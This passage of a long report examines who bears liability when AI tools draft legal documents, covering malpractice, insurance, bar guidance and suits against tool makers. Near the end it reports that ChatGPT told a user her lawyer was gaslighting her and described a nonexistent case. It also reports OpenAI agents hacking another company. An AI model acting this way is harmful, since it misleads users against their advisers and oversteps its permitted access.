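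Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026. Of its 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Of the 587, 116 list a professional sanction. Among entries with a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these figures mix fines with orders to pay the other side's legal fees. Contract disputes were the most common subject, with 135 entries, but the invented material was in the court papers, so these are not cases about AI-drafted contracts.

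The pace may now be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 decisions worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better AI tools for the decline. Some of the apparent decline will disappear as older decisions are added. The database grew by 150 decisions between 10 October and late November, but it then held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions dated from earlier quarters.

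Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 cases and found that most of the lawyers involved work alone or in small firms. Large firms have made the same mistake. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reports that a lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell submitted a filing with more than 40 AI hallucinations.

In England, a judge criticised Pinsent Masons after a junior lawyer filed inaccurate AI-generated material. Goodman reported in the Law Gazette that the judge could read the chat transcript, in which the tool repeatedly reminded the user to check its citations. In a malpractice claim over version B, the saved prompt would show that the lawyer never mentioned data breaches.

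These penalties rarely help clients, because the money goes to the court or the other side. Sanctions can also end the client's case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay the opposing lawyers who had exposed the false citations. A client whose case ends this way could sue for malpractice, but would have to prove that the original case would have gone better with an honest brief.

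### Why claims over AI-drafted documents are rare

No malpractice suit against a lawyer over an AI-drafted contract, will or settlement appears to be public as of early December 2026. In the nearest reported case, *Craddock v. OpenAI*, the owner of a bridal design business sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had written incomplete or inconsistent confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers. According to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), she says she believed her business had more protection than it did. She had no lawyer to sue, so the case will test the liability of a tool maker. The Nippon Life case, also against OpenAI, concerns advice about undoing an existing settlement.

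Lawyers who defend malpractice claims were recently still describing suits over AI errors as hypothetical. National Law Review's *Imagining Lawyer Malpractice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned of "future" cases. Miller and Chu's *The AI mistake problem no lawyer can ignore* (2026) gave examples, such as a trust drafted without regard to tax penalties and a deal document missing key provisions, but named no actual claim.

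Yet Aabid Farouk, the commercial lawyer who receives polished but harmful drafts from clients, told Lawyers Weekly that AI hallucinations are turning up often in corporate and commercial documents as well as in litigation.

One reason is that nobody is paid to look for mistakes in a signed contract. In court, an opponent gains by finding a false citation, and a judge may check it within weeks. Alex Smith of iManage, a software company, told Goodman that mistakes in contracts stay hidden until something goes wrong. Many will never cause a loss. If the supplier had never suffered a data breach, the missing carve-out would have cost the customer nothing.

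There has also been little time for things to go wrong. A 2026 industry report found that 69% of legal professionals used general AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier (cited in Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). Many AI-assisted contracts are therefore less than two years old. If the software contract had begun in January 2026, the breach in year three would not happen until 2028. An error in a will may not come to light for decades.

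A client who sues need not mention AI and may not know that the lawyer used it. Even among the court decisions that Vaquill AI analysed, 466 of the 587 lawyers' entries did not identify the tool.

Many claims never become public. Miller and Chu advise lawyers who find a mistake to fix it before it does damage, for example by checking whether the documents have been signed. If they cannot fix it, they should tell their insurer early. The insurer typically appoints a defence lawyer, who advises on telling the client about the mistake, looks for a way to fix it and may arrange mediation. In version B, a lawyer who noticed the missing carve-out in year one could have asked the supplier for an amendment. The supplier might have wanted something in return, but the customer would not yet have lost $3,000,000.

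The lack of public suits is therefore poor evidence that AI-drafted documents are safe. Serious errors may be rare, or many errors may not have surfaced yet.

### Could a lawyer be negligent for not using AI?

A lawyer's work has to match that of competent lawyers, whose methods change over time. Nobody would now excuse a lawyer who missed a change in the law because he refused to use an online database. Stimmel Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Malpractice* calls AI uniquely suited to drafting and negotiating contracts, partly because lawyers already cut and paste many standard provisions.

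Supporters of a duty to use AI can also point to *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and reliable precaution. In the LegalBenchmarks.ai test, good AI tools matched lawyers on first drafts, and legal AI tools gave far more warnings about legal risk.

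The comparison is weakest on reliability. A radio did not introduce errors, but a drafting tool may change a liability cap without flagging the change. Goodman notes that no reliable accuracy statistics exist for legal AI because the material is confidential. A court would therefore have little basis for saying that a competent lawyer must use it. The 69% figure doesn't provide that basis either, since it covers any use for work, including writing emails. The client would still have to prove that the tool would have caught the mistake.

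The argument for a duty to use AI is stronger for checking documents than for drafting them. A lawyer who writes a contract by hand and then asks an AI tool to look for undefined terms, broken cross-references and departures from the client's written instructions adds little risk, as long as the tool keeps the text confidential and the lawyer decides what to change. As such checks become cheap and routine, a court could reasonably ask why a lawyer skipped them. A duty to use AI for the first draft seems much further off.

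### What malpractice insurers report

Insurers know about claims that never reach a courtroom. In 2026 the insurance broker EPIC published its sixteenth annual survey of companies that insure lawyers against malpractice claims. The 13 insurers that took part together cover more than 80% of the 200 American firms with the highest revenue. Eight reported more malpractice claims than the year before, and seven reported an increase in claims related to AI. Snape and Bolivar, in *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*, both covered this survey, so their articles count as one finding.

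Earlier surveys had recorded insurers' worries about AI but not actual claims. Eileen Garczynski, who runs the survey, told Snape that this year "the answer was yes". The change is real, but the published results measure it only loosely. They count insurers rather than claims, so an insurer with two AI claims counts the same as one with 50, and they do not separate fake citations from faulty contracts. These insurers mainly cover large firms, while most lawyers caught with fake citations work in small ones, so the AI claims may differ from the cases in Charlotin's database. EPIC sells insurance to law firms, so it has some interest in making the risk look serious.

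Drafting errors are already among the more expensive legal mistakes, with or without AI. The largest losses came from big, complex deals, which EPIC says are hard to reverse. Sullivan (2026), in *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks*, reports that only one of 15 claims of $100 million or more appears to have involved litigation. Trusts and estates led in the number of claims, with 77% of the insurers surveyed ranking it in their top three fields. Conflicts of interest were still the leading cause of claims. The survey does not link the rise in AI claims to the largest losses, so it is not evidence that AI is causing nine-figure errors in deals. It does show that a misplaced clause can cost far more than the $3,000 a lawyer typically pays over a false citation.

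### Will the policy pay?

Most malpractice policies did not mention AI in early 2026. Sean Burke, a broker at Jencap, said in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* that the vast majority of law firm policies have no express AI exclusion, and that insurers indicate they will cover claims involving AI if the firm used it appropriately. Insurers ask firms how they use AI at renewal, but Burke described this as largely a formality. He expected firms without written procedures to lose access to the best prices within 12 to 18 months.

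An insurer may refuse to pay even if the policy does not mention AI. In *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*, Bassingthwaighte, risk manager at the lawyers' insurer ALPS, describes two arguments an insurer could use. Policies cover "professional services", and a lawyer who blindly passed on a tool's output arguably provided none. The lawyer also deliberately chose to trust the output, which might trigger the exclusion for intentional acts. Burke similarly suggests that an insurer would say a brief citing six fictitious cases is not a legal service.

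Neither argument looks strong against a claim like the one in version B. The customer hired a lawyer to prepare and advise on a contract, and the lawyer delivered one. Failing to read it properly is the sort of carelessness that people buy malpractice insurance to cover, and an insurer would find it odd to deny a claim because a lawyer had trusted a paralegal's draft. Exclusions for intentional acts mostly concern lawyers who meant to cheat or harm someone. Still, the lawyer might have to sue the insurer to get the claim covered, while the customer waited for its money. Notes showing what the lawyer checked would weaken the insurer's case.

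A law firm that lets the public generate documents with its own chatbot is less likely to be insured for errors. Bassingthwaighte warns that a court could treat the service as unauthorised practice of law, which malpractice policies typically exclude.

Some insurers whose policies did not mention AI are now adding exclusions for it, but the best-known exclusion matters least for drafting errors. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability insurance in January 2026. According to Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A badly drafted liability cap causes only financial loss, which general liability insurance seldom covers anyway.

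AI exclusions matter far more in professional policies, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that they are spreading there too. Insurance Insider US expects law firms to be among the first affected and names Hamilton and Berkley among the insurers changing their wording. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where most insurers still say nothing about AI and claims are open to dispute.

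The law firm Haynes Boone, which represents policyholders, points out that the broadest exclusions could remove cover whenever generative AI was involved anywhere in the chain of events leading to a claim. If most lawyers use AI for something, such wording could remove much of a firm's malpractice cover. United Policyholders, a consumer group, argues that courts read exclusions narrowly and will not enforce one that defeats the purpose of the policy. Haynes Boone advises clients to negotiate the wording at renewal, which is easier for a large firm than for a lawyer working alone.

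Timing makes the problem worse, because malpractice policies normally cover claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the mistake happened. Suppose the lawyer in version B drafted the contract in 2026 under a policy that did not mention AI, and the insurer added an AI exclusion at the 2028 renewal. If the breach happens and the customer sues later that year, the 2028 policy applies, and the lawyer could lose cover for a draft that was insured when it was written. This is another reason to report a known mistake early, since many policies treat a reported problem as a claim made in the year it was reported.

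A policy may cover the error but not the whole loss. If the lawyer's policy has a $1,000,000 limit that includes defence costs, and the defence costs $200,000, $800,000 is left for the customer. That would cover the whole loss if the supplier would have refused the carve-out. If the supplier would have accepted it, the customer would have to seek the remaining $2,000,000 from the lawyer's own assets. Eleven of the 13 insurers in the EPIC survey said they were spending materially more on defence than a year earlier, which leaves less for clients under policies of this kind. Most American states do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance.

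## What do bar associations and legal regulators require?

A lawyer can face professional discipline without having caused the loss that a malpractice claim requires. The customer's lawyer in the software contract could have broken professional rules by sending out an unchecked draft, even if the supplier had never suffered a data breach. Few of those rules mention AI, so bar associations have published guidance, most of it advisory, on how to apply them. Fake citations in court papers prompted much of this guidance, and it fits contracts less well.

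### What Opinion 512 asks for

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary association that writes model rules of conduct, which the states adapt into their own binding rules. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies the existing rules to generative AI.

The first requirement is competence. Lawyers must understand what the particular AI tool can and cannot do, though they need not become AI experts. They may use its output as a starting draft, but may not leave advice or negotiation to the tool alone.

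The committee worried that tools that learn from what users type might reveal confidential information to somebody else. Lawyers need the client's informed consent before putting the client's information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter (the contract between lawyer and client) is not enough. Lawyers can often avoid the problem by removing names, but they have to be careful what else they remove. A lawyer who didn't tell the tool about the customer's fear of data breaches would make the omission in version B more likely.

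Lawyers do not always have to tell clients that they use AI, but they must answer honestly if asked, and must raise it themselves if it affects the fee or if its output will influence a significant decision. The Alaska Bar Association's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & The Practice of Law* (2025), which follows Opinion 512 closely, adds that clients may already expect AI in legal databases such as Westlaw. Using AI in a novel way for substantive work is a stronger reason to tell the client.

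The lawyers who run a firm must set a policy on AI and train their staff. The Alaska committee advises lawyers to check an AI tool's work wherever they would check a paralegal's.

Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge only for the hours they work. At $400 an hour, a contract that takes ten hours to draft by hand costs the client $4,000. If the lawyer instead spends 15 minutes on the prompt and three hours on review, the bill is $1,300. Lawyers who charge flat fees have more flexibility, but the ABA committee warned that charging the same flat fee for much quicker work may be unreasonable. California's bar is more relaxed, suggesting that lawyers build the time savings into competitive flat rates.

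Most guidance treats a general AI subscription as overhead, like office computers, and lets lawyers pass on the actual cost of a tool used for one client if the client knows in advance. Lawyers generally cannot charge for learning to use a tool, though the ABA and Alaska committees make an exception if the client asks for that tool. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that the New York State Bar Association told lawyers not to bill for learning a new tool.

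### How much review does a draft need?

Under Opinion 512, the right amount of review depends on the tool and the task. For example, the committee says a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set showed that the tool's summaries were accurate. Lawyers may need to check less when a tool is built for legal work, especially if they have used it before, or when the task is limited, such as suggesting ideas. However much they review, they remain fully responsible for the work.

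Checking only a sample of an AI tool's work makes less sense for contracts that clients are about to sign than for summaries. One wrong summary among hundreds may not matter, but one missing carve-out in a contract can cost $2,800,000. A test that finds no serious errors can also be misleading, because a tool that makes them in 6% of drafts has about a 1 in 20 chance of making none in a test of 50. Lawyers can check a summary against the original contract, but they have to check a new contract against what the client wants.

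Court papers have stricter rules than contracts. Lawyers owe judges a duty of candour, so they must verify every citation. Since June 2026, New York has required lawyers who use AI for court papers to review them carefully (New York Unified Court System, *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System*, 2026). No similar rule covers contracts, although fewer people are likely to check them.

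Other duties still apply to contracts. Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion 2025-XXX* (2025), the draft of its Opinion 2025-205, also relies on the rule about truthfulness towards third parties. Under the draft, lawyers should verify AI-generated content before sending it to third parties, which would include the other side in a deal.

### Who can discipline a lawyer?

State authorities, not the American Bar Association (ABA), license and discipline lawyers under state rules. The ABA's ethics opinions do not bind the states, but they can influence state authorities, and a lawyer who followed one would have a good defence.

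In California, the State Bar Court recommends serious punishments and the state's Supreme Court imposes them. The State Bar of California's *Attorney John Eastman Disbarred by the California Supreme Court* describes this process in a case unrelated to AI. The State Bar Court's hearing department recommended disbarment in March 2024, its review department agreed in July 2025, and the Supreme Court then disbarred Eastman.

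Discipline usually starts with a complaint, and few clients will complain about a clause they never noticed. The disciplinary system is also busy. The State Bar of California's *Board Recommends NextGen Uniform Bar Exam* projected more than 24,000 complaints for the 2026 fiscal year while the number of staff handling them fell. In April 2026 the State Bar publicised three discipline cases involving AI, all about invented legal authorities in court filings.

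### How the later guidance differs

The Professional Ethics Committee for the State Bar of Texas' *Opinion 705* (2025) requires lawyers to check AI-generated content for errors and to ensure that it "supports the client's interests", so they must also look for clauses that don't serve the client. The Alaska committee took the same position. The Texas committee was more tentative about client consent, concluding that lawyers should consider telling clients about the risks to confidential information and "may need" their consent.

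Oregon's opinion gives the most guidance on when lawyers must tell clients about AI use. They must disclose any use that departs materially from what the client expects. The factors include how new the technology is, how heavily the lawyer relies on it, the risk of incorrect information in the work, and the effect on fees. Several of these would weigh toward disclosure if AI wrote most of a contract, but the committee did not say how many are enough to require it.

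California has gone furthest towards binding rules. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) presented the State Bar's new advisory guidance, which the board approved in May. Under the guidance, lawyers must keep control of strategic decisions and supervise a tool more closely the more it does on its own. They must not let AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with little human involvement, make substantive legal decisions without meaningful supervision and review.

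The State Bar also proposed changes to the official comments on its binding rules. The first draft, which Xira quotes, would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on any AI output they used for a client. After public comments, the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) narrowed this requirement. Lawyers would still have to use professional judgment whenever they use AI, but the explicit duty to verify would cover only the legal authorities they cite, and most contracts cite few or none. The second comment period closed on August 6, 2026. Any change needs the state Supreme Court's approval, and no approval appears to be public as of early December.

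The legislature moved faster, and the governor signed SB 574 on September 30. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and bans lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify AI output and to correct "any erroneous or hallucinated output" in material they use. They must tell courts about AI use in documents they submit, but the statute does not require them to tell clients. Its confidentiality rule is stricter than the ethics opinions. Lawyers may not enter confidential information into a system unless access is limited to people they have authorised and who must keep it confidential, and the statute makes no exception for client consent.

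The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, relies mainly on general codes of conduct. These are binding, and firms must keep records showing they comply. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, advises solicitors on AI and encourages them to discuss its use with clients. In 2025, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe published a guide that applies existing duties such as confidentiality and competence to generative AI, though only national authorities can discipline lawyers. Singapore's Ministry of Law drafted a guide the same year based on professional ethics, confidentiality and transparency.

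| Guidance | Force | Must the lawyer tell the client? | When does the client have to consent? | Record of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | Advisory | If asked, or if AI affects the fee or a significant decision | Before client information goes into a tool that learns from it | Not required |
| Texas Opinion 705 | Advisory | Should consider it if using confidential information | At least if the lawyer is not satisfied that the tool protects the information | Not required |
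| Oregon opinion | Advisory | If AI use departs materially from what the client expects | Before identifiable client information goes into a tool that learns from it | Not required |
| California guidance | Advisory | Must consider it | Before confidential information goes into a tool with material risks | Not required |
| California SB 574 | Binding from 2027 | No such duty | Consent does not lift the ban on insecure tools | Not required |
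| SRA codes | Binding | Must give clients what they need for informed decisions about their case | Before disclosing confidential information, unless the law allows it | Firms must be able to show that they comply |

### Does a lawyer who skims a 60-page draft comply?

A 60-page contract with 500 words a page has 30,000 words, which take two hours to read at a normal 250 words a minute. Suppose the lawyer in version B spends 20 minutes on it, sees nothing odd and signs off.

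If the tool wrote the contract from scratch, the lawyer has almost certainly not met the guidance. The Texas committee expects lawyers to analyse AI output carefully for accuracy and quality, which nobody can do while reading 1,500 words a minute. All of these texts leave the lawyer responsible, so blaming the tool for the mistake would not be a defence.

Now suppose that 54 of the pages came word for word from a contract the firm had already checked. The lawyer runs a comparison, reads the six new pages closely and checks the deal terms against a list of the client's instructions. That might take only 40 minutes, but it probably satisfies Opinion 512, because the task and the lawyer's knowledge of the text justify a lighter review. The list is the most important part, because without it the lawyer could confirm that the standard 12-month cap was unchanged and miss that the customer had asked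 for something else.

SB 574 deals poorly with that mistake. A 12-month cap is neither erroneous in the usual sense nor hallucinated, so a lawyer could argue that there was nothing to correct. The statute preserves the general duty of reasonable competence and diligence, but that duty already existed. The ban on delegation might help more, since a lawyer who barely reads a contract has arguably left the choice of terms to the tool. But Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) criticizes the bill for not explaining what "delegate" means. According to Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight reads the bill as allowing AI to help with drafting as long as lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgement. Another firm, Farella Braun + Martel, doubts in *SB 574 Advances* that the ban will transform how lawyers use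 AI.

Lawyers who fall short of the guidance are not always disciplined. California's competence rule applies only to failures that are intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. A single hurried review of an AI draft could therefore support a malpractice claim without leading to discipline, but a habit of skimming would be much harder to defend.

An investigator would also need evidence of what the lawyer did. None of the American texts in the table requires a record of the review, so the best evidence may be the bill. If a lawyer who charges by the hour and records time honestly skims 60 pages in 20 minutes, the bill will show 20 minutes. A lawyer on a flat fee keeps the time saved by skimming and may leave no such record.

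### Does the guidance add anything?

Critics say bar associations mostly repeat duties lawyers already had. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that Opinion 512 covers many of the same rules as earlier guidance. The law firm Katten's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* suggests Opinion 512 may raise as many questions as it answers. NWSidebar's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025) describes the Oregon opinion as "not plowing any new ground", but says it reassures local lawyers that the national guidance applies to them.

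The Texas committee defends its approach as an attempt to restate principles that lawyers can use "regardless of where the technology goes". That is reasonable, because AI changes so quickly that a rule written around one model's failures would soon be out of date. California's ethics committee similarly sees little need for new rules until AI raises problems that the existing ones do not adequately address.

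Restating a general duty has some value when lawyers keep breaching it, but it is less helpful to lawyers drafting contracts, who need to know how to review a long document that looks right. Rule-makers have given detailed instructions about citations because fake ones embarrassed the courts. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) traces that bill to "a steady stream of cases" in which lawyers and judges relied carelessly on AI. Contracts have produced no similar run of cases, perhaps because their errors stay hidden.

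Guidance can be specific without being tied to a product. For example, a bar association could tell lawyers to compare every AI draft with the client's written instructions and to read every change since the last version they checked. That advice would apply equally well to the drafting tools of 2023 and 2026.

Some bar associations are becoming more specific about AI. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar committee wants AI provisions in the ABA's model rules. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 96-page document approved in October, has separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work and on AI systems authorised to act for a lawyer. California's Supreme Court asked the state bar to consider AI agents, but the first draft of the proposed comments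 never used the term, according to Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*. The bar covered agents only in its advisory guidance.

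## Can the maker of the drafting tool be held responsible?

Malpractice claims, insurance and professional discipline apply only when a lawyer is involved. Someone who signs a lease or a will straight from a chatbot has no lawyer, and can try to hold only the company behind the tool responsible.

In an invented example, Nora asks ChatGPT to draft a two-year lease for her flat at $1,500 a month. The draft includes a clause letting the tenant leave on 30 days' notice. Nora misses it, both sides sign, and the tenant leaves after six months. The flat stands empty for four months, which costs Nora $6,000. The tenant did nothing wrong and the clause is common, so a court would probably hold Nora to it.

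The English law firm Barcan+Kirby warns in *Nippon Life Insurance sues OpenAI for invalid legal advice* that people in this position may have nobody to claim against. The firm has an interest in that message because it sells the alternative to these tools. But as of early December 2026, no court appears to have ordered a tool maker to pay for a bad clause.

### What the terms of use leave

Nora's contract is with OpenAI, which wrote it. In its *Terms of Use* (2026) for individual users outside Europe, OpenAI warns that "Output may not always be accurate" and tells users to check it before relying on it. It supplies the service "as is" and puts any use of the output at the user's "sole risk". It also forbids using output about a person for housing or legal decisions that affect that person, a ban that, read broadly, could cover Nora's lease.

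If Nora proved a breach anyway, the terms would cap OpenAI's liability at what she had paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. She could recover at most $240 of her $6,000 if she paid $20 a month, or $100 if she used the free version. OpenAI also excludes lost profits, and if those include lost rent, she might get nothing. Nora would be in much the same position as the customer in the software contract, whose supplier had also capped its liability at 12 months' fees.

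Users agree to take disputes to private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Small claims are exempt, and many states' small claims courts would accept a $6,000 claim. Arbitration rarely produces a published ruling, which may be one reason so little law exists on chatbots' drafting mistakes.

Some of these terms may not be enforceable. California law governs them, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for deliberate wrongs. That would help a user whom a company had deceived, but not one harmed by an accidental error such as a stray notice clause. British consumers have more protection, because the Consumer Rights Act requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality and bars sellers from excluding that requirement by contract.

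Companies that sell legal documents make similar disclaimers. Rocket Lawyer, which markets an AI service to small businesses, tells customers that it "isn't a law firm or a substitute for one". It lists legal advice among its services, yet states in the same notice that it does not provide legal advice "except in certain jurisdictions". Both statements can be true if outside lawyers give the advice, but customers may struggle to tell which parts of the service a lawyer is responsible for.

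Disclaimers also make it harder to sue a tool maker for malpractice. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), says that such a claim requires some kind of agreement to give legal advice. In October 2025 OpenAI reworded its usage policies to bar "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is involved, but ChatGPT continued to draft contracts for anyone who asked. Another lawyer told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI could now countersue a user for breaking its terms.

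### Negligence and purely financial loss

The cap covers OpenAI's liability "under these terms", so Nora could argue that it doesn't apply to a negligence claim. She would then face the economic loss rule, under which courts in the US and England generally refuse negligence claims for financial loss without injury or property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of households from their homes, and local businesses sued over the customers they lost. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims, partly because such losses have no clear limit.

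Courts make an exception for some special relationships, and the most useful precedent for victims of AI drafting is *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958). A notary who was not a lawyer drew up a will leaving a man's whole estate to his sister. He failed to have it properly witnessed, so the will was invalid and she inherited only an eighth. The California Supreme Court made the notary pay her the difference. She had no contract with him and her loss was purely financial, but the will's whole purpose was to benefit her.

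A beneficiary under a ChatGPT will could make the same argument. Unlike Nora, the beneficiary never accepted OpenAI's terms, so the cap and the arbitration clause would probably not apply. OpenAI would reply that the notary prepared one will for one family, while OpenAI runs a general service and knows nothing about any particular heir. The beneficiary's name would be in the prompt, but no employee would normally have read it. The court in the gas leak case stressed that the exception is for transactions meant to affect a particular person. A judge could plausibly decide either way on whether a chat meets that test.

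Either claimant would also have to show that the maker was careless. One bad draft is weak evidence of that, because lawyers' own first drafts contain errors about as often as the best tools' drafts do. A claimant would have a stronger case with internal records showing that the maker knew its tool often got a certain clause wrong and did not fix it.

### Is a bad clause a defective product?

Under product liability law in most American states, someone injured by a defectively made product need not prove that the maker was careless. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), some litigants and legislators are trying to apply these rules to AI.

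Anyone who sues the maker under product liability law first has to show that a chatbot's output is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom guide ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be like the charts. If someone signs a chatbot's lease without understanding it, the lease seems closer to a chart than to a book. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

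The harder problem is that product liability covers injuries and damage to other property, but leaves financial loss to contract law. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His alleged injury is the kind of harm a product claim covers, but Nora's loss is financial.

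The EU's revised Product Liability Directive won't change that. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Companies cannot use their terms to limit liability under it, so a $100 cap would have no effect. But it compensates only for death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Under its recitals, pure economic loss does not trigger liability on its own. Someone injured by a defective product can also claim lost earnings, but someone in Nora's position in Europe would have no injury.

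A silent edit to a consumer's own document might fall within this gap. For example, if a tool altered a clause in a will saved on someone's computer, the owner could argue that it had corrupted personal data. The claim would probably cover the cost of restoring the file, but extending it to a lost inheritance would be difficult.

The directive leaves national law in place. French law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss, while German law is much more restrictive, so a badly drafted lease could be worth suing over in France but not in Germany. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

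### DoNotPay and its untested documents

American regulators have had more success challenging how these tools are advertised. DoNotPay called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised customers "Perfectly Valid Legal Documents in No Time", including residential leases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a case against it in September 2024.

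According to the FTC's *Complaint*, DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of the documents that most of its legal features produced, and the company had hired no lawyers to do so. The service, which used ChatGPT among other software, asked for few facts. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault, for example, had to describe it in a short phrase and received a half-page letter demanding money. Customers complained that documents were unfit for use. The advertised lease was sometimes unavailable.

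The commissioners approved a final order against DoNotPay 5–0 in January 2025, according to the FTC. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required it to pay $193,000 and email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars it from claiming that its service performs like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people.

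The order covers what DoNotPay claims, so the company could still sell an untested lease if it advertised the lease modestly. The $193,000 payment was also small, equal to a year's fees from about 900 subscribers at $36 every two months. The FTC could use the money for refunds, but refunding a year's fees, $216, would have covered little of a loss like Nora's.

Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, but most states have consumer protection laws that let them sue. Those laws are most useful against a company that promises "ironclad" documents, as DoNotPay did. OpenAI tells users not to treat ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice, which makes it harder for them to argue that they were misled.

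California's bar began pursuing DoNotPay in 2021 over the unauthorised practice of law. According to the FTC, DoNotPay's chief executive promised in January 2022 to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer". The bar sent a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023, but the company was still using the phrase that November.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In the best-known attempt to hold a chatbot's maker responsible, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, which was never a user of the chatbot, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The suit concerns the disability claim that Graciela Dela Torre had settled and then tried to revive.

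According to Nippon Life's complaint (2026), Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's refusal to reopen the case and asked ChatGPT whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied it in February 2025, finding that she had merely had second thoughts. She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) puts her total at 74 filings. One of her papers cited a case that does not exist, and ChatGPT summarized that case when asked about it.

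Nippon Life makes three claims:

- OpenAI interfered with a contract by inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- It aided her abuse of process, meaning her use of court procedures to harass the insurer.
- It practised law in Illinois without a licence.

The insurer wants $300,000 for its legal costs and other losses, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order banning OpenAI from practising law in the state.

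In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that the judge in her own cases should deal with any bad arguments. It also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge and intent that the first two claims require.

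Nippon Life answered that it was suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tool. According to Kalish, it argued that OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. It also cited OpenAI's account of a security incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another company. In that account, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. OpenAI maintains that persistence does not amount to wanting a result. The motion was still pending in October, and no ruling appears to be public as of early December 2026.

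OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT uses no legal knowledge is awkward for a company that also offers a model called Astra for Law. Kalish accuses it of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice while calling it a mere predictor of words. The two descriptions are compatible, since a law library also widens access to justice without advising anybody, but a library doesn't read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that he is manipulating her.

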